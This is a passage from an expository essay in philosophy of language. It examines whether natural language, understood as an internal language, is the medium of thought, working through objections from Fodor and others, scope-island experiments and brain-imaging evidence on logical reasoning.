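The conclusion follows by Leibniz's law, the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. For example, if the burglar is left-handed and the butler isn't, then the butler isn't the burglar. A defender of identification must therefore deny one of the premises. Dupre usually denies premise 1, because he thinks the properties in question belong to public language or to externalization and not to the internal language. A defender can also deny premise 2 by arguing that thought has the property too. Even people who believe they think in public English can make this reply.

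### Language is public

People use language to communicate, so others must be able to hear or see it. A thought has no sound or visible shape. If Anna silently thinks that her host is boring, nobody else at the table can tell. On the usual account, this is why people need language.

Dupre answers that an internal language is part of one speaker's mind, and so is as private as a thought. If Anna says what she thinks, the other guests hear only the externalized sounds. He considers this privacy fairly uncontroversial, but it means that Wittgenstein's argument against private languages, which Fodor had to answer to defend Mentalese, may also apply to the internal language.

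Someone who believes that people think in public English can distinguish the language from particular uses of it. English is public because its speakers share its words and conventions, but a diary entry that nobody else reads is still in English. A silent sentence could be in English too, if inner speech contains real words, which Langland-Hassan doubts. Similarly, two people can have the same thought. The guest next to Anna may share her opinion of the host, although neither can observe the other's thinking.

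### Sentences leave things out

Fodor argued in 2001, and again in 2008, that a sentence often leaves open something that the thought behind it settles. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness*, reduce the objection to two premises, that a medium of thought must be explicit and that natural languages are not. In an explicit language, word meanings and the rules for combining them determine what each sentence says, without help from context. Fodor required this of thought because "a thought cannot be inexplicit with respect to its own content". Someone who hears "He's at the bank" may wonder who "he" is and whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money, but the speaker can't wonder this about their own thought.

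Vicente and Martínez-Manrique also give a more general reason. People have to interpret the sentences of an inexplicit language, and interpreting is itself thinking, so it needs a medium. If that medium were inexplicit too, its sentences would need interpreting in turn. They conclude that the process must end in an explicit medium. But context might determine what an inner sentence is about without the thinker having to work it out, just as the date on which someone writes "today" determines which day the word refers to.

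Dupre explains different kinds of gap between sentence and thought in different ways. "She put the keys in the basket on the floor" can describe two events. Either she took the keys that were in the basket and put them on the floor, or she put the keys into a basket that was on the floor. Someone who has the thought must have one event or the other in mind. On Dupre's account, the internal language builds a separate structure for each:

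- **put [the keys in the basket] [on the floor]**: "in the basket" identifies the keys, and "on the floor" gives the place where she put them.
- **put [the keys] [in the basket on the floor]**: "on the floor" identifies the basket, and the whole phrase gives the place where she put the keys.

As with "Flying planes can be dangerous", only the spoken sentence is ambiguous.

"The dictator's behaviour was sanctioned by the government" may mean that the government approved of the behaviour or punished it. The structure is the same either way, so Dupre appeals to the mental lexicon, the store of words in a speaker's mind. The lexicon has two entries for "sanction" with the same pronunciation, so the example is two sentences rather than one.

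Dupre gives the same answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and doesn't realise that they are the same person. Fodor argued that natural language has only one name here, whereas Mentalese can have two. Dupre replies that the man has two names, which sound the same and refer to the same person. This is less convincing than the answer about "sanction". Linguists have reason to recognise two verbs with opposite meanings whatever a particular speaker believes, but the only reason to say this man has two names is that he thinks there are two people. A believer in Mentalese could say that the difference lies in the man's thoughts, and that Dupre has copied it into the man's vocabulary.

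In "She loved him, and he her", the second half has no verb, but everyone understands one. Most generative linguists assume that the underlying structure contains "loved" twice and that externalization leaves out the second copy. If so, this sentence and "She loved him, and he loved her" are two pronunciations of one linguistic expression. That would explain why the missing verb has to match the one the speaker pronounced, so the sentence can't mean that he hated her. The linguists Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff have criticised the assumption, but if it is correct, the internal sentence leaves out nothing that the thought includes.

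"He stole them from her" needs another explanation, because nobody has a separate word "he" for every man they might think about. Dupre distinguishes a word as a repeatable type from its tokens, the particular occurrences of it. The mental lexicon contains one "he", but each occurrence of "he" in a sentence is a new token, which can refer to a different man. Dupre therefore takes the identification hypothesis to equate token thoughts with token sentences. The distinction also covers words with several related meanings. "Chicken" refers to the animal in "I don't think you should feed the chicken lamb" and to meat in "I don't think you should feed the lamb chicken".

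The distinction between types and tokens doesn't depend on generative linguistics, so people who believe they think in public English can use it too. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that mental processes respond to the structure of representations. If someone thinks "He is tall" about one man and "He is not tall" about another, the thoughts don't conflict, but a mechanical operation that responded only to the words and their arrangement would treat them as a contradiction. To prevent this, the inner tokens would need a further mark showing which man each is about. Spoken English has no such mark, so a defender would have to find it in the internal language.

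In *Nothing is Hidden*, Hinzen more often denies that the thought contains anything extra. Fodor claimed that someone who answers "It's 3 o'clock" has the thought that it is 3 o'clock here and now, in the afternoon. Hinzen points out that a person can say this sincerely without knowing or caring whether it is morning or afternoon. The present tense already connects the sentence to the time of speaking, and adding "now" produces a different thought. "It's 3 o'clock now" is a good answer to "When is it 3 o'clock?", but "It's 3 o'clock" isn't. If the shorter sentence had a hidden "now", both answers should be equally good.

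"It's raining" doesn't name a place, but the philosopher John Perry argued that a place must be part of what the speaker says, because rain always falls somewhere. Hinzen replies that the act of speaking supplies the place, so neither the sentence nor the thought needs a part that stands for it. Two people in Paris watching live pictures of Hong Kong can say "It's raining" about the rain there, because both can see what the remark describes. This explanation works less well for silent thought, since there is no remark for anyone to witness and the thinker is in Paris. Something else would have to connect the thought to Hong Kong, perhaps the thinker's attention to the screen.

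We can often make a sentence more explicit by adding words. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept that "It is raining here" specifies the place that "It is raining" leaves to the context, so people might think in fuller sentences than they speak. "John's car is empty" is harder to make explicit. John may own the car, be driving it or just like it best. If we specify that he owns it, we still have to specify in what way it is empty, and if we say that nobody is inside, "inside" needs explaining too. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suspect that the fully explicit sentence, if there is one, would be too long to use, and they suggest that an argument like this one made Carruthers change his mind about inner sentences.

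Thoughts may also be less explicit than Fodor supposed. The philosopher Charles Travis points out that "Those leaves are green" can be true of dead leaves painted green in some contexts but not others. A person who looks at a tree in spring and thinks that its leaves are green has probably never considered paint, so the thought, like the sentence, may leave open whether painted leaves count as green. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique object that thoughts have to be specific enough to cause actions. Someone who thought only that John was ready, with no idea what for, wouldn't know what to do. This is a good reason to think that thoughts are more specific than some sentences, but they needn't be specific about everything a sentence leaves open.

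### Languages vary

Thought is supposed to be much the same everywhere, but languages vary. Czech has consonant clusters that few other languages allow, Mandarin uses rising and falling tones, and Latin word order is much freer than that of English. A Spanish speaker who says "Tengo hambre", literally "I have hunger", seems to have the same thought as an English speaker who says "I'm hungry". If thoughts varied as much as languages do, it would be hard to explain how anyone can translate.

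Followers of Whorf can reply that thought does vary with language, but Dupre doesn't rely on that reply. He notes that recent disputes about language and spatial reasoning are about differences in vocabulary and about how people habitually think, rather than which thoughts they can have.

A defender of public language can instead distinguish what a thought is about from the inner sentence that carries it. Two people might then have the same belief in different languages, just as two copies of a novel can tell the same story in English and Spanish. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor and Pylyshyn later held that concepts are the same only if they refer to the same things and have the same mental vehicle. They wanted to explain how the concepts of the morning star and the evening star can differ although both refer to Venus. By that standard, someone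 who thought in English and someone who thought in Spanish would never share a thought. The Venus example concerns differences within one person's mind, though, and a psychologist who explains why two hungry people both go to the kitchen may not need so strict a standard.

Dupre answers that the internal language doesn't vary. He compares the English question "What did Harry buy?" with the Mandarin "Húfēi mǎi-le shénme?" ("What did Hufei buy?"). English speakers put "what", the object of "buy", at the beginning, while Mandarin speakers leave *shénme* ("what") after the verb. Linguists can explain the difference in two ways, which the table shows using English words for both languages. Brackets mark a "what" that speakers don't pronounce.

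| Analysis | English | Mandarin | Where the languages differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" moves only in English | what Harry bought [what] | Hufei bought what | In the grammar |
| "What" moves in both languages | what Harry bought [what] | [what] Hufei bought what | In which copy speakers pronounce |

On the traditional analysis, English and Mandarin speakers build different structures for the same kind of question. On the rival analysis, they build the same structure, with one copy of the question word at the beginning and another after the verb. English speakers pronounce the first copy and Mandarin speakers the second, so the difference arises only in externalization. Chomsky and the linguist Cedric Boeckx have suggested treating grammatical variation in general this way. Chomsky wrote in 1993 that the system that builds sentences may be the same across languages, and that in this sense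 "there is indeed only one human language".

The reason to suppose that Mandarin speakers build a copy that nobody hears is that question words that stay in place seem to obey some of the same restrictions as those that move. In English, "Why do you like the people who left?" can't be a question about why they left, because "why" can't move out of the phrase "the people who left". Languages that leave question words in place also rule out certain question words inside phrases like this one, as we would expect if the words had to move in those languages too, but inaudibly. Dupre calls the analysis highly controversial and says he uses it only to illustrate what the identification hypothesis needs.

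Even if the grammar is universal, vocabularies differ, as Dupre accepts. This is harmless if English and Spanish speakers only pronounce the same concept differently. But Pirahã seems to have no word for any exact number. If thoughts are built from the entries in a speaker's mental lexicon, Pirahã speakers might be unable to think about exact numbers, unless their lexicon contains concepts they have no spoken word for.

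### Fodor's regress

Fodor's main objection in 1975 concerned how children acquire a language. Children who grow up with Spanish have to find out that they can leave out the subject of a sentence, as in "Tengo hambre", whereas children who grow up with English have to find out that they can't. Fodor thought of learning as something like testing hypotheses against evidence, which here consists of what other people say. His argument can be set out as follows:

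1. Children learn a natural language by testing hypotheses about it.
2. To test a hypothesis, a child must represent it in some medium.
3. That medium can't be the language the child is trying to learn.
4. If the child had to learn the medium as well, they would have needed an earlier medium in which to represent hypotheses about it, and so on without end.
5. Therefore, children have a medium of thought that they didn't learn and that isn't a natural language.

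Fodor concluded that the language of thought is innate. His own examples were mostly about learning what words mean, such as that "llama" applies to all llamas and nothing else. A child who tests this hypothesis must already be able to think about llamas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how he extended the reasoning from words to concepts. Someone could acquire the concept of a bachelor by confirming that it applies to unmarried adult males, but only if they already had the concepts of being unmarried, adult and male. The concept of red has no such parts, so a hypothesis about what it applies to would have to contain the concept of red itself. Fodor came to believe that hardly any word expresses a concept with parts, so he inferred that the concepts behind nearly all our words are innate.

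Defenders of public language can best reply that the regress rules out English only as the first or sole medium of thought. Even if children start with Mentalese, they may later think in the language they have learned. Harman's incorporation view allows this, and so does *On Fodor's Problem*, by Carruthers, in which sentences combine information that other mental systems must already represent in some way. Fodor could ask why anyone would change medium, since a child who learned English in the way he described could already think whatever English can express. But a new notation can be useful even if it doesn't let us express anything new. It is easier to multiply 38 by 47 than XXXVIII by XLVII, although the numbers are the same.

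This answer gives up the claim that all propositional thought is in a public language, unless the child's hypotheses aren't propositional thoughts, and plausibly they aren't. Maria believes that her bus leaves at ten, but no two-year-old has that kind of belief about whether Spanish speakers may leave out subjects. If children represent such hypotheses at all, the representations probably belong to a specialised system for acquiring language and don't combine freely with beliefs about other things. The regress would then show that this system needs an unlearned medium, but it would take a further argument to show that children's propositional thoughts use the same one.

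One could also deny that learning a language consists of testing hypotheses. Networks that learn from text by gradual adjustment are one possible model of learning without them. Fodor himself later proposed something similar for concepts. In *LOT 2* (2008), he suggested that people form a stereotype of, say, a doorknob by noticing statistical regularities, and that the brain then takes them from the stereotype to the concept by a process that isn't inference. If people can acquire a concept without testing hypotheses about it, they might acquire some of a language the same way. Fodor would presumably have replied that noticing regularities already requires representations, though these needn't amount to a language in which the child can think about doorknobs.

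Dupre accepts Fodor's conclusion that the medium of thought is innate, but denies that this distinguishes it from natural language. In his view, children don't learn their internal language, only vocabulary and how to externalize the structures it builds, including which copy of a question word to pronounce. Children can largely pick these up from what they hear, but they can't hear grammatical structure. If they need to test hypotheses about pronunciation, they can represent those hypotheses in the internal language. Like Fodor, Dupre stops the regress with something innate. He still faces Fodor's problem about words, because children have to connect "llama" with llamas, and the innate grammar doesn't explain where they get the concept.

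### The cost of a universal grammar

Dupre's answers to the objections about publicity and ambiguity don't require everyone to have the same grammar. Linguists who think that English and Mandarin have different grammars can still agree that both are private and that both build unambiguous structures. But his answers to the objections about variation and learning depend on a universal grammar. He acknowledges that linguists, even those in Chomsky's tradition, most commonly attribute some differences between languages to grammar. If English grammar moves question words and Mandarin grammar doesn't, but speakers of both have the same thoughts, then natural language isn't the language of thought in the strict sense Dupre defends.

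Part of Dupre's case for a universal grammar is that an earlier theory ran into trouble. It held that children are born with a grammar that has switches, known as parameters, which they set according to the language around them. To account for all the differences between languages, linguists had to posit more and more switches, each for a very specific difference, until many doubted that the switches explained anything. Dupre suggests it may be better to say the grammar doesn't vary at all. But there are still just as many differences to explain, and a theory that needs many specific rules for pronouncing the same structures may explain no more than one with many switches. The earlier theory's problems might instead suggest that children learn the grammar itself from what they hear.

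In a footnote, Dupre offers a weaker version of identification in case grammars turn out to vary slightly. Each thought would still occur in a linguistic structure, but minor differences between structures, such as whether a question word has moved, wouldn't change the thought. A common core of grammar would determine which thoughts people can have, and the rest could vary. This could also deal with the regress if the innate core were rich enough to represent hypotheses about the parts children have to learn. But if different structures can carry the same thought, variation is no longer a reason to prefer internal language to public language. The defender of public English who compared beliefs to copies of a novel relied on the same idea.

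### Whether the internal language is Mentalese renamed

Dupre says that defenders of the language of thought have traditionally conceived it as innate, uniform across people, private and unambiguous. He argues that natural language, understood as internal language, has all these properties. A critic may reply that he has only moved the name "natural language" from English to Mentalese, since people who say they think in English don't usually mean an unlearned system that nobody can hear.

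Dupre replies that the question is which psychological kinds exist, meaning which systems make up the mind. On the traditional account of variation, a single system is responsible for both the similarities and the differences between languages. On the account he favours, a uniquely human system builds the structures, and older systems, similar to those of many other animals, have come to externalize them. Whether the mind divides up in this way is a matter of fact. If it does, he thinks the uniquely human system deserves to be called "language", because it enables people to use symbols as no other animal does. He grants that this is partly a decision about words, and compares it to classifying tomatoes as a botanist does rather than as a cook does.

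The reply shows that the disagreement is about more than terminology. If separate systems handle thinking and building sentences, as Fodor believed, damage to one might spare the other. Still, Asoulin's apparent disagreement with Dupre is partly about what to call the internal mechanisms of language. Asoulin also gives these mechanisms a part in human thought, but he reserves the term "natural language" for languages such as English and Italian, and so denies that natural language is the medium of thought.

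Even a universal and innate grammar might not produce thoughts. *Minimalist Meaning, Internalist Interpretation* describes the expressions of an internal language as instructions for building concepts. On this view, a linguistic structure is roughly like a recipe for a concept, and another part of the mind has to follow it. The structure could be private, unambiguous and the same in everyone without being a thought, so Dupre's answers to the four objections don't establish that these structures are thoughts. But his hypothesis, unlike Fodor's theory, predicts that nobody can have a propositional thought that their internal language can't build.

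## Sentences that break the grammar but are still understood

People seem to understand some sentences that their grammar can't generate, and Dupre considers these a serious barrier to identifying thought with language. If the limits of people's grammar are also limits on what they can think, a string of words with no grammatical structure should express no thought. Some pairs of English verbs do seem to fit this prediction.

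### "The bed broke" and "The bed made"

English speakers say "Anton broke the bed" and "The bed broke". They also say "Anton made the bed", but not "The bed made". Dupre takes these examples from Collins's *Impossible words again* (2011), and argues that "The bed made" is not only ungrammatical but also fails to express a complete thought. It might mean that somebody made the bed, or that the bed made itself, just as "Anton washed" means that Anton washed himself, and we can't tell which. "The child seems sleeping" is also ungrammatical, but everyone knows what it means.

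If people thought in Mentalese, "The bed made" might be a bad way of expressing a perfectly good thought, that something or other caused the bed to become made. Dupre sees nothing in the concepts of breaking and making that would explain why only one of the sentences works. Beds don't usually break without a cause, any more than they make themselves. He therefore looks for the explanation in the grammar:

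1. A verb's entry in the mental lexicon specifies which participants in an event a sentence must identify. "Break" requires only the thing that breaks, whereas "make" requires both a maker and a thing made.
2. Each noun phrase must have exactly one of these roles. Linguists call this rule the theta-criterion.
3. In "The bed broke", the bed is the thing that breaks, and no required role is left over.
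4. In "The bed made", the bed would have to be both the maker and the thing made, so the sentence breaks the rule.

On a rival account, the grammar does build "The bed made", but nobody can interpret it because the concept of making requires a maker. The limits of thought would then explain why the sentence is odd, as a believer in Mentalese would expect. Dupre replies that an Italian particle seems to occur only with verbs like "break", which suggests that grammar distinguishes the two kinds of verb. But the grammar might distinguish them because the concepts differ.

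The grammatical account also draws on work by the linguists Ken Hale and Samuel Jay Keyser, who hold that many verbs have hidden parts. For example, they think "sing" comes from something like "do a song". Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticised this approach in *Impossible Words?* (1999). Collins accepts that the absence of certain verbs doesn't prove that words have hidden parts, but thinks hidden parts best explain this absence.

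Whichever account is right, the example is weaker evidence for identification than it looks. English speakers can think that something caused the bed to become made, because they can say "The bed was made". They can't get this thought from the words "The bed made". A defender of identification can say that the thought is the structure behind "The bed was made", and a believer in Mentalese can say that "The bed was made" expresses the thought and "The bed made" doesn't. Better evidence would be a thought that nobody can have and that no grammatical sentence expresses, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe one.

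### The new objection

Linguists call a sentence grammatical if the internal language generates it, and acceptable if native speakers find it natural. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked" is grammatical but not acceptable. It follows the ordinary rules (the dog chased the cat, which caught the mouse, which squeaked), but it demands too much of a listener's memory. Dupre points out that if something outside the grammar can make a grammatical sentence sound bad, something outside the grammar might also make an ungrammatical sentence sound good. His objection to the identification hypothesis is based on sentences of this second sort:

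1. People understand some sentences that their internal language can't generate.
2. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses.
3. So people can have some thoughts for which their internal language has no structure.
4. If the identification hypothesis is true, every propositional thought is a structure of the thinker's internal language.
5. Therefore, the identification hypothesis is false.

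For this argument, people must understand the sentences, but the sentences needn't sound natural. The internal language generates structures, not strings of sounds, so a sentence is grammatical in the relevant sense if fairly direct rules of pronunciation derive it from one of those structures. A counterexample to identification must therefore be a sentence that can't be derived from any suitable structure, even indirectly.

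Linguists now recognise more sentences that are acceptable but ungrammatical than they used to. In the early decades of generative grammar, they could accommodate almost any acceptable sentence by adding a rule. They now place much stricter limits on what a grammar may contain, and often prefer to explain an awkward sentence in some other way. Dupre defends the identification hypothesis against the objections about variation and learning by appealing to a simple grammar that everyone shares, but a simpler grammar leaves out more of what people say.

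### Easy and hard cases

Many ungrammatical utterances are no problem for the view that we think in natural language. Someone who says "I, umm, went to the, uh, to the shop" has an ordinary sentence in mind and pronounces it badly. "They is happy" and "Him told me the time" don't seem to be mispronunciations of a correct structure, but listeners probably understand them by repairing them, working out from the words which grammatical sentence the speaker should have used. Dupre cites experiments in which sentences sounded worse the more repair they needed.

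Repair could even support the identification hypothesis. If people thought in Mentalese, they might sometimes get from an ungrammatical sentence to the thought without correcting the grammar. Dupre suggests that if people always need a grammatical version, this would be strong evidence that understanding a sentence consists in building a linguistic structure.

The linguist Adele Goldberg's example "Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" is harder to explain. "Sneeze" doesn't normally take an object, so nobody says "Ivan sneezed Siobhan". But English speakers immediately understand that Ivan's sneeze sent his tooth across the table, and the sentence doesn't sound like a mistake. Jackendoff's example "Siobhan danced the night away" similarly gives "dance" an object that it doesn't usually take. Goldberg and Jackendoff argue that people learn by analogy that verbs can behave differently in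 certain patterns. Dupre compares this to learning formal logic, which people seem to do with general abilities such as memory and inference. If such learning lets people have thoughts that the innate grammar excludes, those thoughts must occur in another medium. But he notes that students of logic may simply translate the formulas into their own language.

Dupre's most difficult example is "This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language". It can mean that one teacher speaks every language or, less naturally, that for every language the department has some teacher who speaks it. Dupre hears both meanings, and so did people he asked informally.

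The standard theory explains the difference by a silent movement. To understand the sentence in the less natural way, people must move "every language" in front of "a teacher", giving a structure like "for every language, there is a teacher who speaks it". But "every language" is inside "who speaks every language", a relative clause that describes the teacher, and phrases don't seem able to move out of relative clauses. This is also why English speakers reject "Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?". Linguists have called relative clauses islands since John Ross described this restriction in 1967.

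A common explanation is that phrases can move only in short steps, stopping at the beginning of each clause on the way. In "What did Rahim claim that he read?", "what" starts as the object of "read", moves to the beginning of "that he read", and then moves to the front of the sentence. A relative clause already has "who" at its beginning, so "which language" can't stop there and would have to leave in one long step. Short steps save effort because the mind doesn't have to keep the whole structure available while it builds the rest. If silent movement follows the same rule, "every language" can't move past "a teacher", and the internal language can't build the structure for the meaning that Dupre hears.

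### Four ways out

A defender of identification could say that "Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" is an unusual pronunciation of an ordinary structure, perhaps the one behind "Ivan sneezed and thereby caused his tooth to move across the room". Similarly, "Siobhan danced the night away" might be a pronunciation of "Siobhan danced until the night was over". People would learn these pronunciations, but not the structures. This would fit the fact that many languages have to mark causation openly, as Japanese does when it changes *agaru* ("go up") to *ageru* ("raise", or cause to go up). English might have the same marker but leave it unpronounced.

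The defender could instead say that these sentences are ungrammatical and that listeners repair them. Dupre describes one way this might work. The listener first builds a frame with a gap for the verb, "Ivan … his tooth across the table", which is a normal structure for a verb like "push". The listener then puts "sneezed" in the gap and takes the sentence to mean that Ivan moved the tooth by sneezing.

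Both proposals risk licensing too much. English speakers reject all of these sentences:

- "Siobhan danced the Tango the night away."
- "Siobhan danced happily the night away."
- "Ivan sneezed violently his tooth across the table."

"Siobhan danced the Tango until the night was over" is grammatical. If a rule of pronunciation can turn "danced until the night was over" into "danced the night away", it should also be able to turn this sentence into "Siobhan danced the Tango the night away", which is ungrammatical. Similarly, a listener who can put "danced" into the gap in "___ the night away" should be able to put in "danced the Tango". We could add that only a single verb fits the gap, but then we would need to explain why.

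This problem may be less serious than Dupre suggests, because he grants that we can tell what the rejected sentences would mean. By the standard he applies to "They is happy", people understand these sentences even though they sound wrong, so the proposals are right to give them a meaning. The proposals don't explain why "danced the night away" sounds so much better than "danced the Tango the night away". Linguists need to explain this, but the identification hypothesis is about which thoughts people can have, not which sentences sound good.

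The problem is more serious for "every language", where a meaning needs explaining. If listeners relax the ban on moving a phrase out of a clause when the movement is silent, then "It was a man who told me that every philosopher loves Frege" should also have two meanings, one of which allows a different man for each philosopher. According to Dupre, it can only mean that a single man made the claim about all of them. The explanation must therefore allow "every language" to leave its clause without allowing "every philosopher" to do the same.

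Another response is that people understand some ungrammatical sentences through a different kind of thought. For example, someone might grasp what happened to Ivan's tooth by picturing it, without building a linguistic structure. The identification hypothesis would then cover only thoughts that have such a structure. Dupre thinks this would be a reasonable refinement of the word "thought" if the exceptions were rare and odd, but that if they were common, the hypothesis would be true merely by definition. The response also doesn't help much with the "every language" example. Pictures and maps are as bad at representing "every" as they are at representing "not" and "or", so the less natural meaning seems to need a language.

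The remaining possibility is that the internal language builds some defective structures and marks them as defective. "It seems the child to be sleeping" is ungrammatical, but people understand it. On a theory that Chomsky and others developed around 1980, the grammar builds this structure, and then a separate rule rejects it because "the child" lacks grammatical case (the property that distinguishes "he" from "him"). If a structure marked as defective can still be a thought, the sentence is not a counterexample to the identification hypothesis. By contrast, the grammar never builds a structure for "What did Rahim believe the claim that he read?", because moving "what" to the front would require too long a step. Dupre says that such sentences are typically impossible to interpret, as the hypothesis predicts. Some readers may still work out what the question about Rahim means, in which case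 it needs repair too.

This explanation depends on the details of the grammar. In more recent versions of Chomsky's theory, a structure with an unassigned case is "uninterpretable" by the systems that deal with meaning. Taken literally, that would mean nobody could think with it. Dupre proposes a weaker reading, that the structure is marked as faulty. But some linguists argue that the grammar never builds faulty structures, which would rule out the explanation. The explanation also can't account for the "every language" example, because the ban on long steps is supposed to prevent that structure from being built.

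Dupre concludes that successfully defending the identification of natural language with the language of thought would probably require all four responses, for different sentences. None of them clearly deals with "every language", but he admits that the example is marginal and may not be strong evidence.

### Whether the hard sentences are ungrammatical

The objection assumes that the internal language can't generate the hard sentences, and linguists could reject this assumption for both kinds of example. "Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" is ungrammatical only if the mental lexicon has a single entry for "sneeze", which takes no object. There may be a second entry that does take one, or speakers may be able to add one on the spot, and Dupre acknowledges that the sentence would then be grammatical. A defender of identification could easily accept this, because Dupre already allows vocabularies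 to vary and children to learn them. But few people can have stored an entry for moving things by sneezing before they met an example like Goldberg's. And if speakers can add entries freely, it is unclear why they don't add one that makes sense of "Ivan sneezed Siobhan".

Supporters of construction grammar, the approach Goldberg favours, reply that people know whole patterns with meanings of their own. One such pattern, roughly "someone does something to a thing along a path", means that the person causes the thing to move. "Sneeze" can keep its usual entry, because the pattern supplies the tooth and its movement. "Ivan sneezed Siobhan" doesn't mention a path, so it doesn't fit the pattern. If such patterns are part of a speaker's grammar, the sentence about the tooth is grammatical and the objection loses one of its best examples. But people learn these patterns from what they hear, and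 the patterns differ between languages, so the older objections about learning and variation would apply again.

The case of "every language" depends on whether silent movement obeys the ban on leaving relative clauses. *Rethinking scope islands* (Barker 2021) traces the claim that it does to a 1976 paper, which based it on two sentences. One was "John has dated a woman who loves every man", which doesn't seem to allow a different woman for each man. Barker collected many everyday counterexamples. A teacher who has laid out some papers may say "you can see the grade that every person got" when each person has a different grade. "Each" leaves relative clauses even more easily than "every", as in "the insurance company that will issue each policy".

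Barker concludes that relative clauses don't in general trap such phrases. Whether a clause traps a phrase depends on the phrase and on the verb that introduces the clause. Verbs of thinking and communicating seem to trap "every" and "each", but "make sure" doesn't. "A student made sure that every invited speaker had a ride" can be true if a different student helped each speaker. This would also explain Dupre's contrast. "Every philosopher" can't escape in the sentence about Frege because it follows "told me that", but "every language" can escape from its relative clause. If so, the internal language generates the less natural meaning of the sentence about the department, and no repair is needed.

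The drawback is that silent and audible movement would follow different rules, since "Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?" is still bad. Barker also mentions a finding from 1982 that Mandarin question words can apply outside islands even though they stay inside them. This makes it harder to argue that Mandarin speakers silently move their question words just as English speakers do aloud, which was Dupre's example of how grammar could be the same everywhere.

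Experiments confirm that people can get meanings of this kind, though not always easily. In *Chinese Scope*, Scontras, Tsai and colleagues showed 30 English speakers pictures in which a different shark attacked each pirate. The participants accepted "A shark attacked every pirate" as true of these pictures 56 per cent of the time and "There is a shark that attacked every pirate" 50 per cent, so putting "every pirate" in a relative clause made little difference. Nineteen Mandarin speakers never accepted the Mandarin equivalent. Someone who believes in a universal grammar would have to say that Mandarin speakers can build the same structure but must pronounce it differently.

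In *Empirical investigations on quantifier scope ambiguities in German*, Philipp and Zimmermann (2020) asked 67 German speakers whether sentences like "There was a fallen tree that blocked every entrance" could mean that there was more than one tree. Some sentences came with a neutral context. In others, common sense favoured the meaning with several trees, since one tree is unlikely to block every road into a city.

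| Position of the "every" phrase | "Yes" in neutral contexts | "Yes" when common sense favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| In the main clause | 39% | 65% |
| In a relative clause | 21% | 50% |
| One clause deeper | 16% | 35% |

On control sentences that clearly lacked the meaning, participants still said "yes" about 10 per cent of the time. The relative clause made the meaning harder to get but didn't rule it out. If it had, we would expect a "yes" rate close to 10 per cent even when common sense favoured the meaning.

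These results don't show that phrases leave relative clauses. Scontras and colleagues suggest that "a shark" starts out inside the clause, as the subject of "attacked", and that people can interpret it there. "Every pirate" then only has to move past "a shark" within the clause, so it doesn't leave the island. The same analysis would let the internal language generate the less natural meaning of the sentence about the department without breaking any rule. Philipp and Zimmermann consider this explanation too, but doubt that people would go through so many steps when a simpler interpretation is available. They also think it's unclear whether German relative clauses are built this way. Whichever explanation is correct, Dupre's hardest example counts against identification only if "every language" has to make a forbidden movement, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

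### Starting from meaning

Another problem for identifying thought with the internal language, raised in a footnote in *Mobile Sequencers* (2024), is that expressions can behave alike in grammar but differ in meaning. For example, "Anna has a cat" and "Anna has a dog" have the same grammatical structure. Dupre can reply that "cat" and "dog" have different entries in the lexicon, but then those entries have to supply much of what makes a structure a thought.

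In a Japanese-language reply to Dupre, *思考の言語と thought structure* ("The language of thought and thought structure"), 三藤 (2023) proposes keeping the identification hypothesis but replacing the internal language with "thought structure". This concept comes from the Meaning First approach, a theory by the linguists Uli Sauerland and Artemis Alexiadou. In most generative theories, the grammar builds a structure, which other systems then interpret and pronounce. In the Meaning First approach, the thought structure already has a meaning, and a mechanism called the Compressor turns it into speech, leaving out information where it can.

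On this theory, an ungrammatical sentence that people understand results from faulty compression. A speaker who says "They is happy" has a complete thought structure but makes a mistake in turning it into words. 三藤 argues that the Compressor can remove information but not add any, so the output keeps the input's meaning. Every thought would then have a structure, and Dupre's objection would disappear. 三藤 also thinks that thought structures are more plausibly universal than grammatical structures, which may still differ somewhat between English and Japanese.

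This might make the hypothesis trivial, since a thought structure sounds like it is just a thought. 三藤 replies that thought structures are much like the representations of meaning that linguists already include in their theories of language, so they count as part of language. But a believer in Mentalese also puts structured thoughts before words, and could accept nearly all of this. Dupre's version was worth testing because it predicted that people can't think what a sentence would have meant if their grammar can't generate it. The proposal gives up that prediction by putting thoughts before grammar.

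## Evidence from brain imaging, aphasia and minds without language

If people reason in English, the brain areas that process English sentences should become active when they reason, and people who lose their English should also lose the ability to reason. Neuroscientists can test the first prediction with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They can test the second by studying people with aphasia, who have lost some or nearly all of their ability to use and understand language, often after a stroke. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) did both in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* and concluded that natural language isn't the medium of abstract logical reasoning, at least in adults.

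### Logical reasoning in healthy brains

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adult native English speakers. To find each person's language areas, they compared the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. They picked out five areas on the left side that responded more to sentences, and confirmed the difference in data they hadn't used for the selection. They call these areas the language network.

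The participants also did some or all of three reasoning tasks, each with a control condition that called for less reasoning:

- In the rule-finding task, participants saw one list of digits turn into another, such as 5 7 into 7 5 7. They had to guess the rule and try it on new lists. In the control condition, a diagram showed them the rule and they only had to apply it.
- In the syllogism task, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Suppose that a block is blue if it is large. It is easy to see that a large block must be blue, and harder to see that a block that isn't blue can't be large. The easy inferences served as the control.
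- In the matrix task, they looked at four geometrical patterns and picked the one that didn't fit. In the control condition, they could spot it at a glance.

The table shows how much more the language network responded to the demanding condition than to the control, as a percentage change in the fMRI signal.

| Task | Comparison | Participants | Extra response | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
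|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sentences against made-up words | 29 | 1.55 | Under 0.0001 |
| Rule-finding | Finding a rule against applying it | 17 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Syllogisms | Hard against easy | 23 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Matrices | Hard against easy | 17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

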